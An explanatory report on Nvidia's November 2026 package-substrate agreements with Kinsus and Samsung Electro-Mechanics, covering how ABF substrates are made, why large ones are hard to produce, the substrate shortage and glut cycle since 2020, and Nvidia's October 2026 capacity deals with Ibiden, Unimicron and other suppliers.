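# Nvidia's November 2026 substrate agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics

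## What a package substrate is and why AI chips need more of it

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia, the American designer of AI processors, announced agreements with two makers of package substrates. These are small multilayer circuit boards that sit between a chip and a computer's main circuit board. A processor needs a substrate to work in a server because its terminals are too small and close together to connect directly to an ordinary circuit board. Under a new agreement, Taiwan's Kinsus Interconnect Technology plans to expand the substrate capacity it dedicates to Nvidia by more than 3.5 times over current levels. South Korea's Samsung Electro-Mechanics amended an existing agreement that supports production at its factories in Sejong and Busan.

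### From the chip to the main board

AI models run on accelerators, processors that do many simple calculations at once. An accelerator is a package of several pieces of silicon. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) describes Nvidia's current accelerator, Rubin, as two processor dies with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is layered memory placed right beside the processor. Each processor die is about the size of a reticle, the largest area a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure.

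The dies and the memory exchange data through wires too fine for a circuit board, so they sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of wiring, often silicon, that connects them. Engineers call this kind of assembly advanced packaging, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC calls its version CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, advanced packaging was the first major bottleneck in AI chip supply, in late 2024 and early 2025.

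The "substrate" in that acronym is the package substrate, which sits between the main board and the interposer that carries the chips. The usual format is the flip-chip ball grid array, or FC-BGA. "Flip-chip" means that the silicon lies face down, so that solder bumps on its wiring side meet matching pads on the substrate. The "ball grid array" is the grid of larger solder balls that joins the underside of the substrate to the main board. Suppliers often call the substrate itself FC-BGA.

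Much of the substrate's job is to connect the closely spaced terminals on a chip to the more widely spaced ones on the main board. *Visiting the 'Bul-ti' Samsung Electro-Mechanics FC-BGA Factory*, Moon's report on a 2022 tour of the Busan plant, gives a spacing of about 100 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre, µm) on the chip and about 350 µm on the board. The same grid of connections therefore takes up roughly twelve times as much area at the board's spacing. According to the Polymer Innovation Blog, a site on electronic materials, the substrate has many layers so that the wires can spread out between the chip and the board. A wire that starts in the middle of a dense grid must pass between or beneath the terminals around it. Once the gaps in one layer are full, any further wires have to go in another layer.

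Delivering power also takes up layers. Rubin can draw up to 2,300 watts, according to Chu and colleagues, compared with 1,000 to 1,400 for Nvidia's previous generation, Blackwell. At about one volt, a round number for processors of this kind, the current is on the order of two thousand amperes through a board a few centimetres across, so whole sheets of copper inside the substrate carry only power and ground.

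The current also jumps whenever the chip's workload changes, and the voltage dips with each jump unless a nearby component supplies charge at once. Multilayer ceramic capacitors (MLCCs) are tiny parts that store and supply this charge. Manufacturers increasingly embed MLCCs and silicon capacitors in the substrate, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia and Samsung Electro-Mechanics co-invest in ABF substrate capacity* (2026). Samsung Electro-Mechanics makes both substrates and MLCCs, and Nam (2026) reports in *Samsung Electro-Mechanics expands substrate, MLCC supply to Nvidia* that the company says the expanded November partnership also covers the capacitors.

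Finally, the substrate holds the package together. Silicon is brittle and the solder joints are small, so the substrate has to stay flat and absorb knocks. Rubin's substrate needs extra support to do this. Chu and colleagues describe a two-part metal lid and an added stiffener, whereas Blackwell had only a lid.

### How manufacturers build an ABF substrate

High-end processors use ABF substrates, named after Ajinomoto Build-up Film, the insulation between their wiring layers. Ajinomoto is a Japanese group better known for seasonings. The film first shipped in 1999 and still dominates fine-pitch wiring layers, according to Electronics360's *Packaging materials may be the next AI roadblock* (2026).

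A factory makes many substrates at once on a large panel. It starts with the core, a stiff sheet of resin and woven glass cloth with copper on both faces. Moon gives a core thickness of about 610 µm for server processors. The factory drills holes through the core, plates them with copper to make vertical connections, and etches the copper on each face into the first wiring layers. It then starts the build-up on both sides of the core.

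Lamination comes first. According to Altium's *Newer PCB Materials*, the operator dries the core at 130 °C for half an hour, a machine cuts and places the film, and a vacuum laminator and a hot press bond it to the surface. As the resin warms, it softens and flows into the gaps between the copper traces below. The operator then peels off the plastic carrier and cures the film at 170 to 190 °C for another half hour. Altium lists the film as 15 to 100 µm thick.

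Next, lasers burn small holes, called microvias, through the build-up film to the copper underneath. The film contains no glass cloth because glass fibres would interfere with the laser. Drilling leaves a smear of resin in the holes, which a chemical bath removes so that copper can stick to the walls. Gotro (2018) describes this cleaning step for both laser-drilled and mechanically drilled holes.

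Factories make the wiring with the semi-additive process. A chemical bath deposits a very thin seed layer of copper over the whole surface, including the holes. The factory covers the seed with a light-sensitive layer, exposes it through a pattern, and washes out channels where the wires should go. Electroplating fills the channels with copper. The factory then strips the light-sensitive layer and briefly etches the panel to remove the thin seed between the wires, leaving the thicker wires in place. Older methods start from a copper foil and use acid to etch away what the design does not need, but the acid also eats sideways into the wires. PCB007 Magazine credits the semi-additive process with the finest lines because it begins on bare film.

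These steps add one wiring layer to each side, and the panel goes back to lamination for each further pair. A 20-layer substrate with two layers in its core needs nine passes. By Altium's figures, drying and curing alone would take about an hour per pass. After the last pass, the factory coats both faces with solder mask, a protective layer with openings only at the contact points. It then finishes the contacts, cuts the panel into individual substrates, and tests them. Samsung Electro-Mechanics counted 21 process steps when Moon visited.

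### Why large substrates are hard to make

The next sheet of film covers any fault in an inner layer, and in practice nobody can then remove it. The overall yield, or share of good units, is therefore the product of the yields of the individual layers. For example, if each of 20 layers succeeds 99% of the time and failures in different layers are unrelated, about 82% of substrates survive (0.99^20). At 98% per layer, only about 67% do. A unit that fails early also keeps adding to the cost, because it shares a panel with good units and uses film, copper and machine time in every later pass.

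The wires leave little room for error. Samsung Electro-Mechanics' product page *High-Density Package Substrates for High-Integration Semiconductors* lists lines 9 µm wide and 12 µm apart in mass production. A speck of dust that size can break a wire or join two together. Each layer also has to line up with the microvias beneath it, on a plastic material that changes size each time it is heated in an oven. If a substrate 110 mm wide stretches by 0.02%, its far edge moves 22 µm, slightly more than the combined width of a line and a gap.

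Warpage is the other difficulty. Materials expand by different amounts when heated, so a board that bonds them together bends. Wing VC's *The ABF Substrate Bottleneck*, an investor's page, gives an expansion of about 30 parts per million per degree for the film and 2.6 for silicon. If the temperature rises by 200 °C, roughly what soldering involves, a point 25 mm from the centre of a package would move outward 150 µm in film alone and 13 µm in silicon. The difference is larger than the spacing between bumps. A real substrate moves much less because its glass cloth and copper restrain the film, but the restraining force also bends the board.

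The mismatch grows with distance from the centre, so it is worse in larger packages. *ZettaLith* (2025), a design study for a very large AI processor, describes this effect in silicon carriers and adds that the chance of a defect rises steeply with area. The same geometry applies to organic boards, though the numbers will differ. Wing VC says ABF substrates deform at about 120 by 120 mm, but this is best treated as a rule of thumb because the lid, the stiffener and the thickness of the core all affect the threshold. *Designing High-Performance and Thermally Feasible Multi-Chiplet Architectures enabled by Non-bendable Glass Interposer* (2025) adopts a bending limit of 150 µm for the packages it models.

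Intel showed a test piece 240 mm square at a packaging conference in 2026, and *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) reports severe warpage in the sample on display. The evidence for Nvidia is weaker. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra reportedly sticking to a dual-die design* relays an unconfirmed report from Taiwan's *Commercial Times* that Nvidia may drop a planned four-die package because it bent so far that the dies lost proper contact with the substrate. SemiAnalysis suspects, in *Jensen Math Changes Every Year*, that Nvidia chose a single-die version of one Blackwell product largely because a smaller interposer and substrate have better yield. This account of Nvidia's motive is speculative but consistent with the physics.

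### Why larger packages use up capacity faster

A common panel measures 510 by 515 mm. It holds 81 packages that are 55 mm square but only 25 that are 100 mm square, ignoring the margins a factory needs for handling and cutting. The larger package therefore takes up more than three times as much of the panel, and its yield is probably lower as well. The table extends the earlier illustration, using hypothetical yields rather than factory data. It assumes that 82% of 55 mm substrates are usable and that defects fall at random over the surface, so a larger substrate tends to have more of them.

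| Package size | Units per panel | Share that survives | Good units per panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 × 55 mm | 81 | 82% | 66 |
| 75 × 75 mm | 36 | 69% | 25 |
| 100 × 100 mm | 25 | 51% | 13 |
| 110 × 110 mm | 16 | 45% | 7 |

Under these assumptions, a panel that gave 66 good substrates at 55 mm gives 13 at 100 mm. Going from 100 to 110 mm increases the area of each package by 21% but reduces the number that fit on a panel by 36%, because there is no longer room for a fifth row and the strip at the edge is wasted.

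Public figures for the outer dimensions and layer counts of Nvidia's packages are hard to find. When Nvidia first showed a Vera Rubin board, which carries two Rubin accelerators and a Vera central processor, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reveals Vera Rubin Superchip for the first time* could establish only that the metal lid was about as big as Blackwell's. A TSMC test piece described by Ahmad and colleagues gives a rough lower bound. It has eight HBM stacks on an interposer of 3.3 reticles, about 2,800 square millimetres, equivalent to a square 53 mm on a side. Rubin's substrate must be larger than that, because Rubin has as many stacks and at least as much processor silicon, and its substrate has to extend well beyond its interposer.

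Intel's Granite Rapids-AP server processor measures 70 by 105 mm, according to Ahmad and colleagues. On an undated page, Samsung Electro-Mechanics says high-performance computing requires substrates of about 110 by 110 mm with 26 layers, but the products it lists there have at most 20 layers in mass production and 22 in samples. In Asia Economy's *Samsung Electro-Mechanics "Expanding High-Value FCBGA Share to Over 50% Within 2 Years"*, a company executive said server substrates have more than four times the area and more than twice the layers of those for ordinary PCs. Multiplying the two gives over eight times as much finished wiring surface per processor.

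The number of packages matters as well as their size. Nvidia sells Rubin mainly in racks, and Chu and colleagues count 72 accelerator packages, 36 central processors and 36 switch chips in each. The Blackwell rack has half as many switch chips. All 144 parts need a substrate, before counting the network cards.

### What "capacity" measures

Because the product varies so much, a substrate maker can state its capacity in several units, and they do not move together. It can count panels. It can count area, as Samsung Electro-Mechanics did when it told Moon that its package substrate output had reached 703,000 square metres in 2021. That is equivalent to about 2.7 million panels of the size above, and those panels could hold some 217 million packages of 55 mm or 67 million of 100 mm, before any losses. (The plant's real mix included other sizes, so the conversion only shows the spread.)

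Area multiplied by layer count is a closer measure of the work a factory does. A line that can run 900 panel passes a day finishes 225 panels if each has 10 layers and needs four passes, but only 100 if each has 20 layers and needs nine. Its owner could report either number with the same machines. DIGITIMES's *AI推升高階ABF載板需求 台系三大載板業者啟動在台灣新一輪投資* (2026), a Taiwanese research note, argues that shipments alone used to drive demand for high-end ABF substrates, but that area, layer count and demand for AI computing now drive it too. The buyer cares about a fourth unit, the number of finished substrates that pass their tests. That number depends on yield and on materials such as film and glass cloth, which can run short while machines stand idle.

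This is why a multiple like Nvidia's "more than 3.5x" for Kinsus is hard to interpret, especially since Nvidia gave no unit. If it refers to panels, and the typical package grows from 75 to 100 mm over the same period, Kinsus would make 2.4 times as many packages and, at the yields in the table, only 1.8 times as many good ones. These sizes are invented, but if packages keep growing, the number of good packages will very likely increase by less than the number of panels.

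The size of the base is just as unclear. The multiple applies to the capacity Kinsus now dedicates to Nvidia, not to everything Kinsus makes, and neither company gave a figure for that capacity in the announcement. If Nvidia has a tenth of a factory today, 3.5 times as much is about a third of that factory. If it has half, 3.5 times as much is more than the whole factory, and Kinsus would need new buildings or new lines. The wording is also ambiguous, since an expansion "by" 3.5 times could mean that 100 units become 350 or, read literally, 450.

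Agreements of this kind often include dedicated capacity, which is production that a supplier sets aside for one customer. It may come from new lines or from existing lines that served someone else, so an increase in one customer's dedicated capacity doesn't necessarily add the same amount to the world's supply. The practice has spread with the shortage. In August, Wang (2026) reported in *AI chip demand revives co-investment deals as ABF substrate capacity fills* that Nvidia, its rival AMD and the large cloud companies were locking in ABF capacity through 2028 and pressing suppliers to plan for 2029 and 2030.

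A capacity prepayment is money that a customer pays in advance to reserve future output, and the supplier often credits it against later purchases. It helps the supplier pay for equipment before that output is ready to sell. Nvidia's agreements with the American packaging company Amkor include prepayments, according to the November announcement in Supply Chain Market's *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners To Support AI Infrastructure Buildout* (2026).

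Qualification is the testing a customer requires before it accepts parts from a new production line. The customer checks sample substrates for electrical performance, flatness and survival under repeated heating and cooling, and the supplier may have to adjust its process and submit new samples. Until the line passes, the customer cannot use its substrates in products, even though its panels can count towards the supplier's installed capacity.

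## Substrate shortage, glut and renewed shortage, 2020 to September 2026

When Nvidia announced its November agreements, ABF substrates were in short supply for the second time in six years. Between the two shortages, substrate makers had more capacity than their orders required. Electronics profit at Japan's Ibiden, the market leader in 2020, fell by more than half in a single year. After that experience, these companies have reason to be wary of building new plants unless a customer shares the cost.

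### The shortage of 2020 to 2022

Intel pioneered ABF substrates in the late 1990s, and their makers' fortunes have since followed the markets for computers and networks. *Shares of this obscure chip component supplier have surged by over 1200%* (Wu and Mochizuki, 2021) describes a boom during the early internet years and a slump when smartphones began to replace PCs in the late 2000s. Demand recovered from about 2018, as companies such as the network-chip designer Broadcom adopted the material for 5G equipment. By then the slumps had made substrate makers cautious. According to SEMI, a chip industry association, they avoided large investments before 2020 because they feared excess capacity, while customers kept pressing them for lower prices.

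The pandemic raised demand for laptops, gaming hardware and cloud services at the same time. In October 2020 a fire damaged a plant in northern Taiwan belonging to Unimicron, the island's leading substrate maker, and a second fire followed in February 2021. Some of Unimicron's customers, including AMD, moved orders to two smaller Taiwanese makers, Nan Ya PCB and Kinsus. 3D InCites (2021) put Kinsus's share of the world ABF market at about 6% and cited a report that yields on high-end products were 70% or lower at all three substrate makers.

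Broadcom told customers that a lack of substrates would lengthen the wait for its main router chips from 63 weeks to 70, according to an unnamed person quoted by Wu and Mochizuki. Intel warned in July 2021 that revenue from PC processors would fall from the previous quarter, partly because of the substrate shortage. Substrates cost little compared with the products they delayed, from about 50 cents each to a little over $20 for those used in the best server processors. One analyst thought Nan Ya could raise its prices by 35% in 2022.

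The makers expanded, but new lines take time to become productive. In July 2021 industry sources told DIGITIMES that Kinsus would add 30 to 40% a year to its ABF capacity at Yangmei, in northern Taiwan, from 2021 to 2023. Three such increases would multiply capacity by 2.2 to 2.7. The same sources said yields on these substrates usually start at 30 to 50% and climb slowly. A line whose yield rises from 40% to 80% doubles its output of good substrates without new machines, so some of the supply from an expansion begun during a shortage arrives long after the plant opens.

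New processors also needed substrates that were harder to make. Most of the big makers expected the bulk of their new capacity to start up in 2022, but Liu and Ke's *ABF substrate supply to remain constrained in 2022* reported that more demanding designs and poor yields could still limit growth in actual supply. That December, Unimicron's chairman, Tzyy-Jang Tseng, expected supply to stay at least 20% short of demand throughout 2022. He said the shortage might start to ease only after most of the new capacity opened in 2023 (Liu and Ke, *ABF substrate supply to see 20% shortage throughout 2022, says Unimicron*).

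### Which customers helped to pay

Intel went furthest to secure supply. By mid-2021 it had reserved dedicated capacity for about five years at Unimicron, Ibiden, Shinko (another Japanese maker) and Austria's AT&S, according to DIGITIMES's sources. It also had a joint-venture plant with Unimicron at Yangmei, due to start commercial production in the second half of 2022. Tom's Hardware's *Microchip Substrate Shortage Is Expected To End by 2022* also listed Samsung Electro-Mechanics among Intel's expanded partnerships. Other large chip companies offered suppliers equipment or money, and AMD's chief executive said the company was investing in dedicated capacity.

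Nvidia, by contrast, offered higher prices, according to Tom's Hardware. The publication did not know which suppliers received the offers. Automotive chipmakers had less to offer, and people familiar with the matter told Wu and Mochizuki that these companies struggled to get priority. By July 2021, Unimicron had allocated most of its ABF capacity up to 2025.

Ibiden's new plant at Ono, in central Japan, shows how long the response could take. Ibiden had 28% of the world market for package substrates in 2020, according to Morgan Stanley MUFG. It bought the site in 2021, and Intel and other large customers had asked for the capacity, according to a *Nikkei* report relayed by the Taiwanese news site Anue (陳 [Chen], 2022). Ibiden was already building another plant nearby, at Kawama, for ¥180 billion. In May 2022 it said it was running at full capacity and still could not meet demand.

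In April 2023, Japan's economy ministry (METI) also approved a subsidy of up to ¥40.5 billion for Ibiden's FC-BGA production at Ono, according to its *供給確保計画の概要* (2023). The subsidy could cover no more than a third of the cost, so Ibiden would have to spend at least ¥121.5 billion to receive all of it. Under the approved plan, supply would start between July and September 2025 and continue for at least ten years. The shortage had already ended when the ministry approved the subsidy.

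### What a small surplus did to profits

In July 2021, during the shortage, Citigroup analysts expected ABF supply to grow by 16% a year through 2024 and demand by 18 to 19%. Over three years, those rates would raise demand relative to supply by only 5 to 8%, so the shortage could end even if demand fell only slightly below the forecast.

PC sales slowed sharply from the summer of 2022, but server orders made up for this at first. Ibiden's *2023年３月期 決算短信〔日本基準〕(連結)* (2023), its results for the year to March 2023, show electronics profit up 10%. But the company warned that large cloud companies were now holding back investment too, and it forecast a fall in group profit. Ibiden's own spending was at a peak, with ¥121.5 billion of fixed assets added to the electronics business that year, up from ¥54.8 billion the year before. It said it would finish both the Kawama and Ono plants on schedule.

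The fall was steeper than Ibiden had forecast. Ibiden's *２０２４年３月期 決算概要（連結）* (2024) provides the next year's results, which complete the table. The table covers Ibiden's electronics business, which is mainly package substrates but also includes other circuit boards.

| Year to March | Sales (¥ billion) | Operating profit (¥ billion) | Profit as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 237.0 | 55.1 | 23.3% |
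| 2023 | 250.7 | 60.6 | 24.2% |
| 2024 | 190.7 | 27.3 | 14.3% |

The annual figures understate how bad the first quarter of the downturn year was. According to Ibiden's *２０２４年３月期 第1四半期 決算概要（連結）* (2023), electronics sales from April to June 2023 were ¥10.5 billion lower than a year earlier, and operating profit fell slightly more, by ¥10.7 billion. A substrate plant has to pay for its buildings, machines and most of its staff whether or not it has orders. Depreciation alone cost Ibiden's electronics business ¥45.5 billion in the year to March 2023, or 18% of its sales.

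Industry sources estimated ABF oversupply in 2023 at only 5%, according to summaries in DIGITIMES's *News tagged Unimicron*. That seems too small to explain a 24% fall in Ibiden's sales, unless customers were also using up stocks they had bought during the shortage. Ibiden did expect PC makers to be working through inventory until the second half of its financial year. When buyers use up their stocks, substrate makers' orders fall by more than final demand does.

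Weak demand had also lowered capacity utilisation, the share of a plant in use, at Taiwan's four largest substrate makers since the second half of 2022. Unimicron cut its investment budget again in July 2023. By January 2024, sources were telling DIGITIMES that ABF prices had probably reached their low point but were unlikely to return to their old peak that year.

Prices may have stopped falling then, but profits took much longer to recover. Ibiden's *2025年３月期 決算短信〔日本基準〕(連結)* (2025) reports group sales of ¥369 billion and operating profit of ¥47.6 billion for the year to March 2025, both almost unchanged from the year before. Unimicron earned NT$0.04 a share in the last quarter of 2024, down from NT$0.66 in the previous quarter, according to Quartr's *Unimicron Technology (3037) Q4 2024 earnings summary*. A single quarter can include one-off items, though, and Unimicron also makes ordinary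 circuit boards. The sources who estimated the 5% surplus had expected a shortage of 5 to 8% in 2024 and 2025.

Ibiden's long-term plan was further off. Its *Integrated Report 2023* (2023) gave a group sales target of ¥620 billion for the year to March 2026. Actual sales were about ¥416 billion, according to The Shashi's company history, *Ibiden*, which is a third below the target and roughly what Ibiden had sold three years earlier.

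### How AI hardware filled the idle lines

AI servers could absorb the surplus quickly because their substrates are much larger than those in PCs and have more layers. The Samsung Electro-Mechanics executive's comparison implies that a server substrate has eight times the wiring surface of a PC substrate, so a million extra server processors would use as much capacity as eight million PCs. In practice, PC capacity is harder to convert than this suggests, because a line set up for small substrates with few layers may have poor yields on large ones with twenty. A maker can therefore have idle machines for PC products while it turns away orders for AI products. Unimicron's weak sales in 2023 were in mid-range ABF substrates, and the shortage that DIGITIMES reported in early 2026 was at the high end.

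The new demand came from server processors and switch chips as well as accelerators. AI systems need server processors to run ordinary software and switch chips to pass data between machines. The need for server processors grew with the spread of AI agents, which carry out long tasks by using other programs. In NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 26 August, chief financial officer Colette Kress said that agents were making demand for data-centre processors grow faster. Kress expected Nvidia's sales of them to more than double in the following financial year. Nvidia's networking revenue had grown by 18% in one quarter. Cloud companies' custom chips, which compete with Nvidia's accelerators, also use ABF substrates.

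*The ABF substrate data center roadmap* (Uko, 2026) links the new bottlenecks to larger accelerator packages as well as soaring demand.

The substrate market appears to have turned from glut to shortage between late 2025 and early 2026. Unimicron's net income was still falling in the third quarter of 2025, down 38% even though sales rose 12%, according to Quartr. In December, DIGITIMES described Taiwanese makers as leaving their post-pandemic capacity cuts behind. Unimicron's fourth-quarter profit then exceeded that of the first three quarters combined, according to a February 2026 DIGITIMES headline. By late February, the company was raising substrate prices and had increased its 2026 investment budget to NT$34 billion.

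DIGITIMES's *AI客戶不只搶料、更要搶產能 ABF載板缺口看至2028* (2026) dates the return of outright undersupply to the first half of 2026 and attributes it to processors, accelerators and custom chips. Wang (2026), in *AMD opens EFB front beyond CoWoS, putting Taiwan substrate trio in play*, reported that order visibility, meaning how far ahead a maker can see its orders, extended two to three years in June. Order visibility differs from a lead time, such as Broadcom's 70 weeks in 2021, because a customer can order years ahead for delivery on a date of its choosing, but it does show that buyers had begun to plan around scarcity. Taiwan's three leading makers had restarted their expansions, and in August Kinsus reported a stronger second quarter and new capital spending.

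Ibiden's Ono plant opened as the glut was giving way to a new shortage. Ibiden began building it in December 2022, as PC demand was weakening, and finished in January 2025. According to Evertiq's *Ibiden expands IC substrate production with Ono plant* (2025), Ibiden scheduled mass production to begin in stages from October 2025, mainly for AI servers. Going from buying the land to making substrates took four years. Intel and others had wanted the plant during the earlier shortage, and Ibiden continued the project through the slump, so it was ready for the next shortage. Ibiden announced further investment in high-performance substrates on 3 February 2026, in a notice listed by Yahoo Finance Japan.

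Investment alone could not increase substrate output immediately. In February, Unimicron raised prices during a persistent shortage of glass fibre. By September, the main bottleneck was moving from materials to equipment, according to Wu (2026) in *AI chip upgrades shift substrate supply bottleneck from upstream materials to equipment*. That would be expected with so many makers expanding at once, since they all need similar laminating, drilling and plating machines. According to an April DIGITIMES headline, the supplier Eclat Forever Machinery had large orders for substrate equipment and visibility to 2027.

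### Customers begin to pay again

AT&S has given the fullest public account of how the new expansions work. On 13 June 2026 it announced that AMD and another leading technology company had agreed key terms for more capacity in Kulim, Malaysia. AT&S (2026) put the investment at €1.5 to 2.0 billion and described it as "fully supported and financed by long-term customer commitments". It said in the same notice that those commitments were still subject to final negotiation and execution.

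The money will add capacity at the existing plant and equip a second, unused building. It will also pay for a new site for substrate cores and advanced circuit boards, according to the longer statement that AT&S (2026) published two days later. The empty building should save time, since Ibiden needed about two years to build Ono. AT&S did not name the second customer, but Schwarz-Goerlich reported in *AT&S invests up to €2 billion in Malaysia plan* that industry sources told Reuters it was Intel. AT&S's chief executive, Michael Mertin, expected at least five leading American technology companies to be among its partners. The company's shares rose more than 28% on the first trading day after the announcement.

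AT&S's revised forecasts suggest that customers will pay early. The company raised its planned capital spending for the year from €400 million to between €1.0 and 1.2 billion, yet still expected its operations to bring in more cash than it spent. That would be difficult without outside money, and AT&S said the agreements include customer payments that should lift revenue and earnings in the current year. It raised its revenue growth forecast from 30–35% to 45–55%, assuming that supplies of glass-fibre mats, already tight, would not get significantly worse.

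AT&S argued that the AI boom is larger and will last longer than the industry's usual cycles. It may be right, but it made this argument while asking investors to accept a much larger spending plan. Mertin also said that AT&S would probably pay no dividend for the current year or the next.

In July, Wang (2026) reported in *AI demand pushes global ABF substrate market into shortage* that pressure on supply would last through 2028. In August, Wang reported that Nvidia and other large buyers had locked in capacity through 2028, and that customers were again investing in their suppliers' expansions. If a new site took as long as Ono, which took four years, a maker would have to choose it by about 2026 to have output in 2030, the last year for which buyers wanted plans.

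The closest precedent for these bookings is the previous shortage. Unimicron said in July 2021 that most of its ABF capacity had been allocated to customers up to 2025, yet utilisation at Taiwan's big makers had weakened by the second half of 2022. Allocation evidently did not guarantee that customers would keep every line busy. Capacity described as "locked in" may be more secure, particularly where a customer has already paid, but that depends on what each contract requires if the customer wants fewer substrates. Unless those terms are known, a booking through 2028 is better evidence of what buyers expected in August 2026 than of what they will buy in 2028.

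### Nvidia's forecast in August 2026

Nvidia's own expectations were high and still rising. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taipei in June that capacity was tight throughout the supply chain. He said Nvidia had already raised its own capacity "by 2x" for the second half of the year, according to Taipei Times' *Nvidia to expand capacity through next year* (2026). Nvidia's revenue was $96.2 billion in the quarter that ended on 26 July, 106% more than a year earlier.

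On the August call, Kress forecast revenue growth of about 70% for fiscal 2028, which roughly matches calendar 2027. Analysts had expected 44%, according to Fortune (2026). Kress called this "a supply-constrained outlook" and expected supply to remain a bottleneck at least until the end of that year. Huang said that Nvidia had never before given guidance for a full year ahead. It did so partly to give suppliers the same figures as customers and shareholders, because all of them were committing large resources. Such a forecast would help a substrate maker decide whether to build, though it does not oblige Nvidia to buy anything.

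Kress's statement about demand is harder to interpret. The transcript has "Customers' forecasts point to our growth doubling next year." Taken literally, this means the growth rate would double, which from a rate of about 100% would triple revenue. Axios (2026), in *Nvidia projects 70% revenue growth in 2028*, took it to mean that revenue could double, as did Martin (2026) in *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, an analysis for the trade publication CRN. The rest of the call supports this reading. Three analysts referred to demand growth of 100% in their questions, and Huang answered each without correcting the figure. When another asked what growth would be without supply limits, Huang said only that it would be "a lot higher".

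Martin estimates from these statements that Nvidia could leave more than $100 billion of demand unmet. The estimate starts from analysts' average forecast of $411 billion in revenue for the current financial year. Growth of 70% would take that to about $699 billion, while doubling it would give $822 billion. The gap is about $123 billion, or 15% of what customers say they want.

The $411 billion base looks reasonable. Nvidia's first two quarters brought in about $178 billion, and it forecast $108 billion for the third. The fourth would have to reach about $125 billion, a 16% rise, slightly slower than the 18% it had just reported. The gap depends much more on the growth rates. It would shrink to $103 billion if supply allowed 75% growth and widen to $144 billion if supply allowed 65%.

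Customers' forecasts, which are not orders, are the least certain part of the estimate. A buyer who expects to receive only part of what it asks for has a reason to ask for more. If true demand were 10% lower because customers had overstated their needs, the gap would fall to about $41 billion. At 15% lower, it would disappear. Delivery times suggest that much of the demand is real, since some resellers who spoke to Martin reported waits of up to a year for complete systems. But long waits also lead buyers to order too much, as the stocks left over from the last shortage suggest.

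Revenue is also an imperfect measure of how much hardware Nvidia sells. Kress said price increases would take effect in the first quarter of fiscal 2028, so 70% more revenue will probably mean less than 70% more equipment, and substrate demand may grow at a different rate.

The whole gap cannot be attributed to substrates, either. Martin describes memory as the biggest constraint that Nvidia cited, and Kress singled out no other component, noting both its scarcity and its "extreme" prices. When a Goldman Sachs analyst asked Huang to rank the constraints, giving memory, chip manufacturing and data-centre power as examples, he replied that the entire supply chain was challenged. Neither Kress nor Huang mentioned substrates during the call.

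## Nvidia's October 2026 agreements with six suppliers

On 21 October 2026, eight weeks after Kress's forecast, Nvidia announced that it was working with six suppliers to expand manufacturing capacity, dpa-AFX's *NVIDIA To Expand Global Manufacturing Capacity To Meet AI Demand* (2026) reported. Ibiden, Unimicron and Samsung Electro-Mechanics make substrates. Amkor packages chips, and Taiwan's KYEC (King Yuan Electronics) tests them. Siliconware Precision Industries (SPIL), also Taiwanese, joined the programme to make optical parts. Huang said, "Demand is extraordinary. Capacity is the constraint," according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Targets 2.5 Times Current Substrate Capacity Over Three Years* (2026).

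Nvidia already worked with most of these companies. In June, it had listed SPIL, KYEC, Unimicron and Kinsus among its key partners in Taiwan. Samsung Electro-Mechanics was the newcomer to Nvidia's substrate supply. The November agreements extended this programme four weeks after it began.

### The target for substrates

Nvidia plans to raise the substrate capacity available for its products to 2.5 times the October 2026 level within three years, according to DoNews's *英伟达携手六大供应链伙伴扩产* (2026), the fullest account of the terms. EconoTimes gives the same target. The summary line on the DoNews page omits the Chinese word for "to" and, read literally, gives a total of 3.5 times, but the body of the article supports the smaller figure.

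The target covers Nvidia's own supply, so both new and reassigned lines count towards it. Some of the first increase will come from existing lines, since Samsung Electro-Mechanics is to start with its current Korean production. As with the Kinsus multiple, neither account gives a unit.

The three substrate agreements support the target, but the published terms do not show how much each contributes. For example, if Ibiden's Ono plant hypothetically provides 40 of every 100 units Nvidia now uses, and Nvidia keeps the same share of the plant, tripling Ono's capacity would provide 120 units, an increase of 80. Nvidia would still need 70 more from Unimicron, Samsung Electro-Mechanics or another supplier. If Ono provided only 20 units today, the other suppliers would have to add 110.

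### Ibiden and the Ono plant

Nvidia is prepaying Ibiden billions of dollars for capacity at its Ono plant, according to DoNews. Ibiden aims to triple the plant's capacity, and the additional lines should begin ramping up in the first quarter of 2028. DoNews doesn't give the exact sum or a date for full output.

Ibiden had decided to expand its Ono plant well before October. In February its board approved the second part of a ¥500 billion, three-year investment plan, mainly for that plant, according to I-Connect007's *Ibiden Approves ¥500 Billion Electronics Investment* (2026). The company has since announced two more rounds of spending. The table combines figures from 박's *日 이비덴, AI 반도체 기판에 2조엔 투자 추진…공장동 4개 신설* (2026), Chiang's *Ibiden expands AI packaging substrate capacity for Intel from 2029* (2026), and Morningstar's *Ibiden Plans $1.07 Billion Investment to Boost GPU Packaging Materials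 Capacity* (2026). GPUs (graphics processing units) are the type of accelerator Nvidia sells. Ibiden's fiscal years start in April, so its fiscal 2027 ends in March 2028.

| Announced in 2026 | Amount (¥ billion) | Main purpose | Planned start |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 220 | Gama plant (sometimes rendered Kawama) | In stages from fiscal 2027 |
| February | 280 | Ono plant | In stages from fiscal 2027 |
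| 29 October | 151 | Substrates for server processors | 2029 |
| 30 November | 171.5 | GPU substrates at Ono | Fiscal 2030 |

The first quarter of 2028 is the last quarter of Ibiden's fiscal 2027, so the date in Nvidia's programme fits February's ¥280 billion investment. The two later rounds start too late to contribute to that ramp. The October round also seems to be for a different customer, since Chiang's headline links it to Intel.

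In June, *輝達預付款力挺 IBIDEN砸5000億日圓搶攻AI載板商機* (吳, 2026) described the ¥500 billion February expansion plan as backed by an Nvidia prepayment. Ibiden was less specific in its 2026 integrated report, where, according to 박, it said it was investing by agreement with customers, who were bearing part of the cost and paying advances. The October announcement tied an Nvidia prepayment specifically to Ono.

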